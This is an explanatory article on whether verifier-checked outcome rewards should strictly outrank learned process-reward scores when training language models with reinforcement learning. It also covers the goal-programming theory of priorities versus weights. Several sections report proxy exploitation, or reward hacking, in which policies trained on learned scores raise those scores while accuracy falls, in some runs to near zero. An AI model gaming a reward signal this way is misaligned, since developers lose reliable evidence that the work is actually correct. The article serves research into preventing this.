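# Should verified outcome rewards take strict priority over learned proxy rewards?

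## Verified outcomes, learned scores and the ways to combine them

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a number called a reward for each attempt, and changes so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. Developers use this method to improve large language models at mathematical reasoning, programming and using software tools. For these tasks, they can often get rewards both from a program that checks whether the finished work is right and from a second trained model that estimates how good each part of the work looks. The check is fairly dependable but provides little information, while the estimate provides much more but is sometimes wrong, so developers who have both must decide how much weight to give each.

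### Two marks for one solution

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses a school problem as an illustration. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14.

Suppose a language model is being trained to solve an algebra problem. The model is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible response. A *response* is one complete attempt, here a written solution. A *verifier* compares the last line with the correct answer, 14, and gives an *outcome reward* of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the verifier would run a test suite. If the model wrongly expands 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7 and arrives at 7, the verifier gives the response 0, the same reward as a blank page.

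A *process reward model* (PRM) is a trained model that scores each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1. A good one would give the equation a high score and the faulty expansion a low one. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether people would mark a step as positive, negative or neutral, using about 800,000 human labels across 75,000 solutions. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes a cheaper method that needs no human labels. Another model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as good if at least one attempt reaches the known answer. The solution's score is the lowest score among its steps.

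Multiplying five step scores of 0.9 gives 0.59, while taking their minimum gives 0.9. The first PRM predicts whether a step is correct, and the second predicts whether the step can still lead to the right answer. Either PRM gives a *learned score*, a graded estimate of quality that stands in for what the developer wants. The developer wants a high *success rate*, the probability that a response drawn from the policy truly does the task. The verifier's pass rate also estimates the success rate, and is much closer to it in a case like this.

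Learned scores are attractive because they can grade each step of a response. Verifiers usually need a known answer and give one mark at the end, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider too sparse to improve the steps in between, in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. According to Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, step scores also speed up learning because they show which part of a response deserves credit. *Math-Shepherd* provides some early evidence that step scores help. They raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, against 81.8% for a learned reward that scored only the complete solution. Both rewards were learned, so the result favours dense over sparse scores but doesn't show how learned step scores compare with a verifier.

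### How a reward becomes an update

Much current training turns rewards into updates with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. For each prompt the policy produces a *group* of G responses, 64 in their experiments. Each response i receives a reward r_i, and GRPO compares it with the rest of its group:

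$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The result is the *advantage*. The next update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. In a group of eight with two correct responses, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Under outcome reward, every token of a response receives the same advantage, so training reinforces unnecessary steps in a correct solution as strongly as the steps that solved the problem.

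If all eight responses fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every numerator in the formula are also 0. The denominator is 0 too, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the group gives the policy nothing to learn from. The same happens when every response succeeds. More generally, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with k correct responses out of G, the update is the average direction that favours the correct responses minus the average direction that favours the wrong ones, all multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. The multiplier is largest for an even split and zero when all the responses are correct or all are wrong. GRPO also penalises drift from a reference model, so the policy may still move a little after such a group, but that movement doesn't come from the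 task.

Such groups are common. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two groups out of three. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups of eight with no contrast, all right or all wrong, at 44%. *DAPO* (2025) presents the popular remedy of discarding these groups and sampling other prompts until the batch is full. This keeps the computation useful but does not help with the discarded problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls them the "dead zone", because more attempts will not help where the chance of success is exactly zero. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems in that work within sixteen attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems and relative performance across training checkpoints.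 This correlation does not show which causes the other, since a weaker policy also fails more problems.

A learned score breaks the tie between two failed responses if, for example, it gives one 0.9 and the other 0.2. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) shows that when all responses share the same outcome reward, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean, which leaves only the differences in process reward. If a developer adds the two signals into one reward per response, the weight on the learned score also cancels in a group of failures, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The two responses above get advantages of +1 and −1 whether that weight is 0.8 or 0.01, so even a lightly weighted learned score determines the whole update when the verifier gives every response the same reward.

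### Proxy exploitation

That is a problem because a higher learned score does not always mean a better response, and training pushes the model toward the exceptions. *Proxy exploitation*, a form of reward hacking, is a rise in the learned score without a rise in the success rate.

The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. This "gold" model ranked pairs of responses, and on its rankings they trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and watched both scores. At first both rose. Later the gold score turned and fell while the proxy's score went on climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold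 score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they began. The constant α sets the early gain and β the later loss, and the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, which puts the peak later and higher, but any positive β still produces a peak. The set-up was synthetic, and the policy had no verifier to answer to, so the result describes a learned score left in sole charge. The problem persists in 2026: when Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small policy on competition problems with a PRM's scores as the only reward, the score reached its maximum within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero.

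### One group under several rules

A developer who has both signals needs a rule for combining them. For example, suppose four responses to the fraction problem each have a verifier's mark v and a learned score p. Responses A and B both reach 14, but A takes a laborious route that the PRM scores poorly. Response C is very well written but ends at 7. Response D is wrong and muddled.

| Response | v | p | Weighted sum 0.2v + 0.8p | Strict priority | Gate v(1 + p) |
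|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.44 | second | 1.3 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.76 | first | 1.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 | third | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | fourth | 0 |

Responses like C occur in practice. Lightman and colleagues sought out "convincing wrong-answer" solutions to show their labellers, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

A *weighted sum* adds the two signals with fixed weights. With 0.2 on the verifier and 0.8 on the learned score, the wrong answer C (0.72) scores higher than the correct answer A (0.44). In GRPO, the advantages are then about −0.33 for A and +0.83 for C, so the update makes a correct solution less likely and a wrong one more likely. Choosing other weights avoids this, and in this group any verifier weight above 0.375, with the remainder on the learned score, puts A above C. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) shows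 more generally that if learned scores run from 0 to 1, a verifier weight above 0.5 puts every correct response above every wrong one in any group. Such a sum gives the same order as strict priority and differs only in the distances between the responses.

*Strict priority*, or lexicographic order, ranks responses the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same. The verifier's mark comes first, and the learned score separates only responses with equal marks. The four responses therefore rank B, A, C, D, and no learned score could lift C past A. G3PO, proposed by Pronesti and colleagues, converts this order into evenly spaced advantages from +2 to −2, so B gets +2, A +0.67, C −0.67 and D −2. The size of a gap in learned score does not affect these advantages. If C had scored 0.21 instead of 0.9, it would still have received −0.67.

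*Gating* counts the learned score only when a condition holds, usually that the response passed the verifier. The gate v(1 + p) scores A at 1.3, B at 1.7, and the two failures, C and D, at 0. Like strict priority, it ranks B above A and both above C and D, but it doesn't rank C against D. The difference is small in this group but large when every response in a group fails, because strict priority still produces an update and this gate doesn't. A developer can also gate the scores of individual steps, as in *VeriGate* (2026).

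*Staging* changes the learned score's influence during training, for instance by starting with a large weight and reducing it to zero. A *constraint* optimises one quantity while keeping another within a limit. For instance, it can maximise the learned score while keeping the success rate within a set *tolerance* (an accepted loss) of the best achievable. The limit can also apply to something other than success. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes maximising a proxy reward under a cap on the policy's divergence from its starting point as a consensus recipe. The cap restrains proxy exploitation but sets no minimum success rate. The simplest choice is to leave the learned score out of the objective. A and B then both get +1, C and D both get −1, and a group made up only of failures provides no training signal.

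"Priority" can also apply to either responses or policies. *Response-level priority* ranks every response that passes the verifier above every response that fails. Under *policy-level priority*, no gain in the average learned score justifies a lower success rate, measured over everything the policy might produce. Sorting a handful of samples by the response-level rule does not by itself guarantee that the trained model will satisfy policy-level priority.

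Anyone who trains a model with both verified outcomes and learned scores has to decide whether the verified outcomes take strict priority, and at which of these levels, even if only by accepting a default. The current default is mostly to add the two signals, and Pronesti and colleagues observe that developers rarely combine them in any other way. Their test cases suggest that the choice arises widely, since they include mathematics, medical examination questions and the assessment of clinical trials for bias, all tasks in which long reasoning ends in a checkable answer. Training can reinforce polished wrong answers like C if the verifier has too little priority. Giving it too much may discard the only information available on problems the policy cannot yet solve, and makes training rely more on a verifier that can itself be mistaken.

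## What goal programming shows about priorities and weights

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan activities such as production and transport, have been choosing between priorities and weights for more than sixty years. Their main method is *goal programming*. González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, trace it to work that Abraham Charnes and William Cooper did at the end of the 1950s, partly on linear programs that have no solution. A linear program is the problem of finding the plan that maximises or minimises a linear quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints, such as limits on labour. When the constraints contradict each other, no plan satisfies them all, but a planner can still find one that misses them by as little as possible.

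### Targets and deviations

The planner starts by giving each objective a target. If plan x achieves f_i(x) on objective i and the target is b_i, then

$$f_i(x) + s_i - e_i = b_i$$

where s_i is the shortfall and e_i the excess, neither of them negative. The planner then minimises the unwanted deviations. A shortfall in profit usually counts, for instance, and an excess doesn't.

*Weighted* goal programming multiplies each deviation by a weight and minimises the sum. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, credit this form to Charnes and Cooper in 1961. It is also called Archimedean, after the property of ordinary numbers that enough copies of any positive amount will exceed any other amount. A large enough gain on a minor goal can therefore make up for a loss on a major one.

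*Preemptive*, or lexicographic, goal programming instead arranges the goals in levels of strict priority. Ignizio (1985), in *An Algorithm for Solving the Linear Goal Programming Problem*, describes this as having "non-Archimedean weights", since no finite gain at a lower level makes up for any loss at a higher one.

Solvers usually handle the levels one at a time. McGraw-Hill's textbook *Supplement to Chapter 16* (2021) gives the example of a company planning three new products. Its first-priority goals are to employ no more than 4,000 people and invest no more than $55 million. Its second-priority goals are to earn a long-run profit of at least $125 million and employ at least 4,000 people. The first stage minimises the overruns on workforce and investment. Many plans have no overruns, so the second stage treats both limits as fixed constraints and minimises the weighted shortfalls in profit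 and employment. The resulting plan employs 4,000 people, invests the full $55 million and falls $8.75 million short of the profit target. If the overruns had been unavoidable, the second stage would have held them at the lowest value found in the first.

The textbook gets the same answer from one linear program by multiplying the first-priority weights by M, a "huge positive number". How large does M have to be, and is any number large enough?

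### Corners and curves

Suppose a planner wants two quantities, v and p, to be as large as possible, and v matters more. Here v can be any amount, not just 0 or 1. The feasible points (v, p) form a triangle with corners (10, 0), (9, 6) and (5, 9). The weighted sum is wv + p. A linear function over a triangle always reaches its maximum at a corner, so only 10w, 9w + 6 and 5w + 9 need to be compared.

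| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Strict priority for v | (10, 0) |
| Weighted sum, w above 6 | (10, 0) |
| Weighted sum, w between 0.75 and 6 | (9, 6) |
| Weighted sum, w below 0.75 | (5, 9) |
| Priority with a tolerance of 1 on v | (9, 6) |
| Priority with a tolerance of 0.5 on v | (9.5, 3) |

The threshold is 6 because moving from (10, 0) to (9, 6) gives up one unit of v and gains six units of p. If w is above 6, that move lowers the weighted sum, so maximizing the sum selects the same point as strict priority.

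*Preemptive Goal Programming Using Objective Functions*, from the software company FICO, describes a procedure in which the solver finds the best value of the first objective, turns it into a constraint with some tolerance, and then optimises the next objective. The tolerance can be a fixed amount or a percentage. A tolerance of 1 requires v to be at least 9, and the largest p available is then 6. Halving the tolerance gives (9.5, 3), a point that no weight singles out, because at w = 6 every point on the edge has the same weighted sum, and at any other weight the sum is highest at a corner.

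Now replace the triangle with a curved frontier, v = 10 − p², with p at least 0. Strict priority still picks (10, 0). The weighted sum is w(10 − p²) + p, its derivative in p is 1 − 2wp, and so the maximum is at

$$p = \frac{1}{2w}, \qquad v = 10 - \frac{1}{4w^2}$$

For w = 6 this gives p of about 0.083, and for w = 1,000 it gives 0.0005. No finite weight reproduces strict priority, because p stays above 0 for every finite w. This happens because the frontier is level at the top, where giving up a small amount δ of v raises p by √δ. The gain in p per unit of v given up is 1/√δ, which grows without limit as δ shrinks, so for any finite weight a small enough reduction in v raises the weighted sum.

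The difference may not matter in practice. A weight of 5 already limits the loss of v to 0.01, and on this curve a tolerance of 0.01 leads to the same point. An engineer who can accept a small loss can use either method, but raising w can't reduce the loss to zero.

The same contrast appears in controllers for automated driving, which rank safety rules above traffic law and traffic law above comfort. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of penalising a broken rule. Under suitable linear conditions, a penalty proportional to the size of the violation can reproduce the ranking exactly at a finite weight, but a squared penalty cannot if breaking the rule slightly would improve a lower-ranked objective. With a squared penalty of large weight w, the violation shrinks roughly as λ/(2w) and its square as λ²/(4w²), where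 λ is the gain per unit of violation. Setting λ to 1 gives the formulas for the curved frontier.

### When equivalent weights exist

Hanif Sherali and Allen Soyster proved the classic results on when a weighted sum can replace a priority order. In *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs*, Sherali (1982) proved that equivalent weights exist when the objectives and constraints are linear, characterised the full set of them and gave two ways to construct them. In *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*, Sherali and Soyster (1983) proved that in the linear case some finite weights give the weighted problem exactly the same solutions as the lexicographic problem. They also gave counterexamples outside the linear case for which no finite weights work. The theorem guarantees suitable weights for any given linear problem, but it doesn't guarantee that one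 set of weights will work for every problem, and it doesn't cover curved frontiers.

Linearity helps because it rules out arbitrarily favourable small trades. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) proves this and gives a sufficient ratio between the weights. Suppose all the coefficients in the objectives and constraints are integers. From any plan that isn't lexicographically optimal, the planner can move in an improving direction whose entries are integers of size at most Δ, the largest absolute determinant of any square submatrix of the constraint matrix. Along that direction, the highest-priority objective that changes improves by at least 1, while the changes in lower objectives are bounded. If each level's weight is N times that of the level below, the improvement outweighs those changes whenever N is at least 3Δ times the largest sum of absolute coefficients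 in any one objective. When the variables must also be integers, the bound grows by a factor equal to the number of variables.

For the triangle above, Δ is 21 and each objective has a single coefficient of 1, so the guaranteed weight is 63. Any weight above 6 would work here, so the general bound is safe but more than ten times larger than necessary.

For convex problems, Hajieghrary and colleagues give a geometric test. It uses the line through the point that strict priority selects, along which wv + p is constant. The weight w works if the whole feasible region lies on one side of this line. In the triangle, every w of at least 6 works, though at exactly 6 the rest of the edge is also optimal. On the curved frontier, only the line v = 10 meets the condition, and it gives p zero weight, which leaves p out of the objective. This agrees with a theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts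 in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) that every point on the frontier of a convex problem is optimal for some weighted sum, provided that weights may be zero.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) lists linearity, convexity and Boolean (true-or-false) objectives among the assumptions under which researchers have constructed equivalent weights. The curved example is also convex, so convexity alone does not guarantee that equivalent weights exist.

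Problems with a finite number of options are simpler. Let g be the smallest nonzero difference in v between two options, and R the largest difference in p. Any w above R/g makes every gain in v outweigh every loss of p. Such a weight reproduces the entire strict-priority order, while the weights in the linear theorem only have to select the same best plans. In the triangle with w = 7, for example, the weighted sum correctly chooses (10, 0) but ranks (9.4, 3.6) above (9.5, 0.9), although strict priority ranks (9.5, 0.9) higher.

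A large ratio between weights is a poor guide to whether they meet these conditions. Engineers often use weights such as 100, 10 and 1 for safety, law and comfort. In simulated driving, Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated weights that were nearly equal in nine of the eleven scenario types they could calibrate. In cases that constrained the comfort weight, it had to be at least about 89, but the usual rule gave 10. No single set of weights was valid at all the moments they sampled within an episode, and the median set was no longer valid at the next control step. The right weights depend on which constraints are active, so they can change even when the priorities don't.

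### Why lower goals drop out

In the triangle, strict priority would choose (10, 0) even if the second corner were (9, 6,000) instead of (9, 6). Only one point maximises v, so p doesn't affect the choice. Ogryczak (2001), in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, states the general rule that lower levels become redundant when a higher level has no alternative solutions. In the textbook procedure, the solver stops when the first stage has a unique answer.

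A lower-priority goal can also lose its influence after several stages. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Multi-Objective Programming*, describe a chair factory with four goals, in order of priority: a profit of at least $9,000, at least 30 idle hours of labour, at least 25 idle hours on the lathes, and a profit of at least $9,500. After the second stage the profit was $9,482, just short of the final goal. The third stage cut it to $9,000 to free lathe time and still missed the lathe target by about 4.3 hours. The fourth goal then had no effect, because any further profit would have worsened the result on a higher goal.

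Planners do write such models without noticing. *Redundancy in lexicographic goal programming* (Amador Hidalgo and Romero, 1989) examined 20 published cases and found that almost 26% of the priority levels played no part in the optimisation. The planners had stated preferences about these goals, but deleting them would not have changed the answer.

Redundancy is even more likely when the first objective varies continuously. In *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) generate many possible paths for a robot and compare their costs. Two paths almost never have exactly the same first cost, so strict priority amounts to ranking them on that cost alone. Razzaq and colleagues therefore treat costs within a tolerance of the best one as equal.

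With two goals, allowing a tolerance adds an error no larger than the tolerance on the first goal. With three, Razzaq and colleagues show that the resulting loss on the third goal has no upper limit. Suppose two plans score (10, 5, 100) and (9.5, 9, 0), larger numbers are better, and the tolerance is 1 on each of the first two goals. Strict priority chooses the first plan. With tolerances, both plans pass the first stage, which raises the best available second score from 5 to 9. The first plan's 5 is now too low, so the planner chooses the second plan and gets 0 on the third goal instead of 100.

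The tolerance also has to be measured from the best value, as it is in their method. Treating any two plans as tied when their first values are within 1 of each other can produce a cycle. Under that rule, (9.2, 1) beats (10, 0) and (8.4, 2) beats (9.2, 1), but (10, 0) beats (8.4, 2).

### No single number for the whole order

Weights are one way to turn two quantities into a single score, but Razzaq and colleagues prove that no formula for such a score can reproduce strict priority when the quantities are continuous. The standard argument starts by supposing that some function u(v, p) gives a higher number to every preferred point, where v has strict priority over p. For each value of v, u(v, 1) would have to be greater than u(v, 0), leaving an interval between them. The intervals for two different values of v could not overlap, since every point with the larger v must rank higher. Each interval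 contains a fraction, so every v would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such function exists.

This doesn't contradict Sherali's theorem. A utility function has to rank every pair of options correctly, while equivalent weights only have to give the same best plans in one problem. Razzaq and colleagues conclude from their result that no weighted sum can guarantee the lexicographic optimum. That is true of weights meant to work for all continuous problems, but the triangle shows that a particular problem can have equivalent weights. If all costs are whole numbers with a known maximum, weights can reproduce even the full lexicographic order. Razzaq and colleagues do this by giving each cost a weight M + 1 times that of the next, where M is at least as large as any cost.

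### Criticisms and replies

The most basic objection to strict priority is that no gain in p, however large, justifies any loss in v, however small. McCarl and Spreen prefer weights because they think people are willing to make trade-offs at the margin. They concede that weights are hard to discover and that a priority order is the easiest system to specify. Ogryczak and Lahoda likewise note that a planner with priorities needs weights only for goals on the same priority level. Ignizio called lexicographic goal programming one of the most widely used approaches of its kind, though its popularity doesn't refute the objection.

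Setting targets is a better answer, because a goal then takes precedence only until it reaches its target. In the chair factory, the first $9,000 of profit had the highest priority and the next $500 the lowest. The exchange rate is unlimited below the target and may be zero above it. This makes the objection less serious but doesn't remove it, since the factory would still give up any amount of idle time to avoid falling $1 short of $9,000.

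Ogryczak shows that fixing the weight on an objective's secondary term can exclude some *efficient* solutions, meaning those that can't improve on one goal without losing on another. Only those with bounded exchange rates between goals remain available, whereas his lexicographic version can reach every efficient solution. This limitation matters only to a planner who would accept an unlimited exchange rate.

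Careless priority setting is a separate problem. Romero's *Handbook of Critical Issues in Goal Programming* (2014) covers "naive prioritization" and redundancy in the same chapter. *Goal programming for decision making*, by Tamiz, Jones and Romero, includes redundancy checks in its survey of techniques. These checks can find goals that have no effect, but can't show whether the priority order is right.

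Ogryczak and Lahoda warn that tiny changes in a problem's coefficients can dramatically change the lexicographic solution, which is the one strict priority chooses. Suppose the triangle's corners were (10, 0), (10, 6) and (5, 9). Strict priority would choose (10, 6). If a small revision to the data moved that corner to (9.999, 6), the choice would jump to (10, 0), giving up 6 units of p to keep 0.001 of v. A weighted sum with w = 7 would stay at the revised corner, and so would priority with a tolerance of 0.001. Ogryczak and Lahoda add that, under reasonable assumptions, the solution is stable when the planner changes the targets.

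Targets can also be too low. In the original triangle, suppose the planner sets targets of at least 8 for v and at least 5 for p. The point (8, 5) meets both targets, so it gets a perfect score in goal programming, although (9, 6) is better on both. Ogryczak and Lahoda consider such inefficient answers the most serious weakness of the method and show that they can occur even when the planner can't attain all the targets.

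Tamiz and colleagues describe techniques for detecting inefficient answers and restoring efficiency. Ogryczak and Lahoda prefer to change the objective with the *reference point method*, which keeps improving outcomes after they reach their targets. Ogryczak also describes a version by Carlos Romero and colleagues that first minimises the total shortfall and then maximises the total excess. With equal weights, this version moves the answer from (8, 5) to (9, 6). These methods deal with the low targets, but the planner must still decide what to put first.

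### Single answers and averages

How much of this applies to verified rewards depends on what the developer is ranking. A verifier that scores each response 0 or 1 produces frequent ties, because at least two of any three responses must get the same score, so the learned score often affects the order. If learned scores also range from 0 to 1, a weighted sum with more than half its weight on the verifier gives the same order as strict priority, because the gap between the verifier's two scores is as large as the largest possible difference between learned scores.

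A policy's success rate is an average that can take any value between 0 and 1, so two policies will almost never have exactly the same rate, except in special cases such as when both solve every problem. Strict priority between policies, as in lexicographic reinforcement learning, therefore usually ignores the average learned score. Measuring the rate on 1,000 attempts makes ties possible, but the smallest gap is then 0.001, so a weighted sum needs a weight above 1,000 on success to guarantee the same order. At a success rate near 50%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 0.016, sixteen times that gap. Without a tolerance, a developer would often reject a policy with a better learned score because of a difference in success rate that may not exist.

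## The case for ranking correct answers first

Supporters of response-level priority use the learned score only to rank responses that received the same verdict from the verifier. They argue that the verifier is more reliable, since it seldom passes a wrong answer, while a reward model often gives one a high score. The reward model's mistakes should then do less damage, because no learned score can rank a failed response above one that passed.

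*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two signals on 750 answers that three language models gave to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based checker passed 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. With a pass mark of 1, AceMath, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, passed 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. With a pass mark of 7, it still passed 18.1% of the wrong answers, and it passed fewer correct ones than the checker did.

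AceMath does better at comparing answers to the same problem. Treating the checker's verdicts as correct, Tao and colleagues found that in the median group of answers, a correct answer outscored a wrong one 92% of the time. But in 13.7% of groups, the score was little better than chance. Training can make such errors much worse. When they trained a policy on AceMath's scores alone, using problems with hard-to-check answers, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100. With easily checked problems, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there.

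These figures give more reason to trust a pass than a fail. The best checker rejected almost a third of the correct answers, and the strictest rejected nine in ten. Pronesti and colleagues concede that under a strict ranking, such errors affect the update at full strength.

### How G3PO turns a ranking into an update

G3PO, the method of Pronesti and colleagues, ranks a group by verdict and then by PRM score. The response in place ρ, counting from the top, gets the advantage

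$$A = 2 - \frac{4(\rho - 1)}{G - 1}$$

Responses that tie on both signals each get the average of their places. The formula comes from *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which introduced it for tasks without a verifier, such as summarising. Reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of responses, so Choi and colleagues trust the order of their scores but not the size of the gaps between them.

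Suppose six of the eight responses in a group are correct. The table compares G3PO with GRPO under two rewards, a weighted sum that gives the verdict a weight of 0.8 and the outcome reward alone.

| Verdict | Learned score | G3PO | Weighted sum | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 0.9 | +2.00 | +0.71 | +0.58 |
| pass | 0.8 | +1.43 | +0.66 | +0.58 |
| pass | 0.7 | +0.86 | +0.60 | +0.58 |
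| pass | 0.6 | +0.29 | +0.55 | +0.58 |
| pass | 0.5 | −0.29 | +0.49 | +0.58 |
| pass | 0.4 | −0.86 | +0.44 | +0.58 |
| fail | 0.6 | −1.43 | −1.64 | −1.73 |
| fail | 0.3 | −2.00 | −1.81 | −1.73 |

G3PO gives the two lowest-scored correct answers advantages of −0.29 and −0.86, so the update makes them less likely. In a group of eight, this happens to any correct answer ranked fifth or lower. But on average the correct answers get +0.57 and the wrong ones −1.71, almost the same as under outcome reward. G3PO therefore keeps the overall push towards correct answers in this group, and uses the PRM to divide it unevenly among them.

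The two methods differ more when only one of the eight responses is correct. Outcome reward gives that response an advantage of about +2.65, and G3PO gives it +2. Pronesti and colleagues consider this a benefit of G3PO, because GRPO's largest possible advantage grows with group size and G3PO's doesn't.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in several ways. They tested each version on seven benchmarks, from grade-school problems to olympiad questions, and sampled 32 answers per question.

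| Signals used | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Can a wrong answer rank above a correct one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and PRM | G3PO | 42.1 | no |
| Verdict and PRM | GRPO, 0.8 on verdict | 39.5 | no |
| Verdict and PRM | GRPO, 0.5 on verdict | 37.5 | no |
| Verdict and PRM | GRPO, 0.2 on verdict | 36.0 | yes |
| Verdict | GRPO | 37.4 | no |
| Verdict | Rank formula | 36.0 | no |
| PRM | GRPO | 36.4 | yes |
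| PRM | Rank formula | 37.1 | yes |

G3PO also beat outcome reward on medical exam questions (65.2% against 62.7%) and on judging the risk of bias in clinical trials (59.5% against 57.7%). On the bias task, a model trained earlier with programmatic checks of each reasoning step scored 60.8%. That method needs steps that a program can check, which the exam questions lack.

Pronesti and colleagues then trained for three times the usual number of steps to see how far each policy would exploit the PRM. G3PO reduced proxy exploitation compared with an equally weighted sum, but did not stop it. With G3PO, the mean PRM score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy fell by 0.5 points, from 78.1% to 77.6%. With the sum, the PRM score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell by 1.6 points, from 76.4% to 74.8%. Responses grew from about 400 tokens to 740 with G3PO and 981 with the sum.

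All the policies had 7 billion parameters, and each mathematics result comes from a single training run. Sampling 32 answers per question gives a more precise score for a trained model, but doesn't show how much that score would change if training were repeated. G3PO beat the best weighted sum on all seven benchmarks, by 1.5 to 4.2 points, but every comparison used the same two trained models, so chance differences between their training runs could have affected all seven.

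### Whether the order explains the gain

Pronesti and colleagues' own comparison casts doubt on their conclusion that the benefit comes from the verifier's strict priority. A weighted sum that gives the verdict a weight of 0.8 ranks the answers in every group in the same order as G3PO, so the order can't account for the 2.6-point difference between the two methods. Applying the rank formula to that sum would reproduce G3PO, because the formula uses only the order.

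Their explanation of the longer run has the same problem. They say G3PO lost less accuracy because the PRM can't rank a wrong answer above a correct one, but the PRM can't do that under the equally weighted sum either. With PRM scores between 0 and 1, that sum gives a correct answer at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.5.

G3PO changes the spacing of the advantages. In the group of eight above, differences between responses with the same verdict make up 43% of the total squared advantage under G3PO, but less than 1% under the weighted sum that puts 0.8 on the verdict. The method with "strict priority" therefore gives the learned score far more influence on this update. That influence only reorders responses with the same verdict, but the result is hard to count as evidence for trusting the PRM less.

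The rank formula also produces larger updates. Choi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected squared size of the random part of the gradient is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) times GRPO's, or about 1.71 times for a group of eight. If GRPO's steps were too small, larger steps alone could make the rank formula look like a better method. Step size probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because Pronesti and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels much of any uniform increase. They also found that G3PO's gradients were steadier. G3PO's median gradient size was 0.27, against 0.22 for GRPO, but its gradients never exceeded twice their median, while GRPO's did on 7% of steps.

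The rank formula also doesn't help much by itself. It lowered the average from 37.4% to 36.0% when applied to verdicts alone, and raised it from 36.4% to 37.1% when applied to PRM scores alone. The large gain appeared only when the formula used both signals. A direct test of priority would keep the rank formula and change only the order, for example by ranking responses on a weighted sum that gives the verdict a weight of 0.2. Without that run, and with only one seed per method, the experiment is stronger evidence that G3PO works as a whole than that ranking correct answers first explains the gain.

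### HERO's two bands

HERO, which Tao and colleagues propose, puts the priority into the rewards and leaves GRPO to calculate the advantages. It splits each group by verdict and stretches the learned scores in each part to fill a fixed band. Let u be a response's position between the lowest and highest learned scores in its part, from 0 to 1. Its reward is then

$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if it failed} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if it passed} \end{cases}$$

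HERO gives failed responses rewards between −α and α, and passing ones rewards between 1 − β and 1 + β. These ranges are separate only if α + β is below 1. HERO's definition allows each constant to be as large as 1, so it doesn't guarantee that every correct answer outranks every wrong one. If both were 0.6, a wrong answer could earn 0.6 and a correct one 0.4. But Tao and colleagues set both to 0.05 or 0.1, which leaves a wide gap.

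With both at 0.05, the six correct answers in the group of eight get advantages between +0.46 and +0.69, and the two wrong ones get −1.61 and −1.84. These values are close to those from the weighted sum in the first table. HERO ranks the eight responses exactly as G3PO does, but it reinforces all six correct answers.

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the learned scores vary widely. As written, the formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same number, and GRPO would cancel that number when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The multiplier can therefore have an effect only if it scales the advantages instead, as the name "variance-aware advantage reweighting" suggests.

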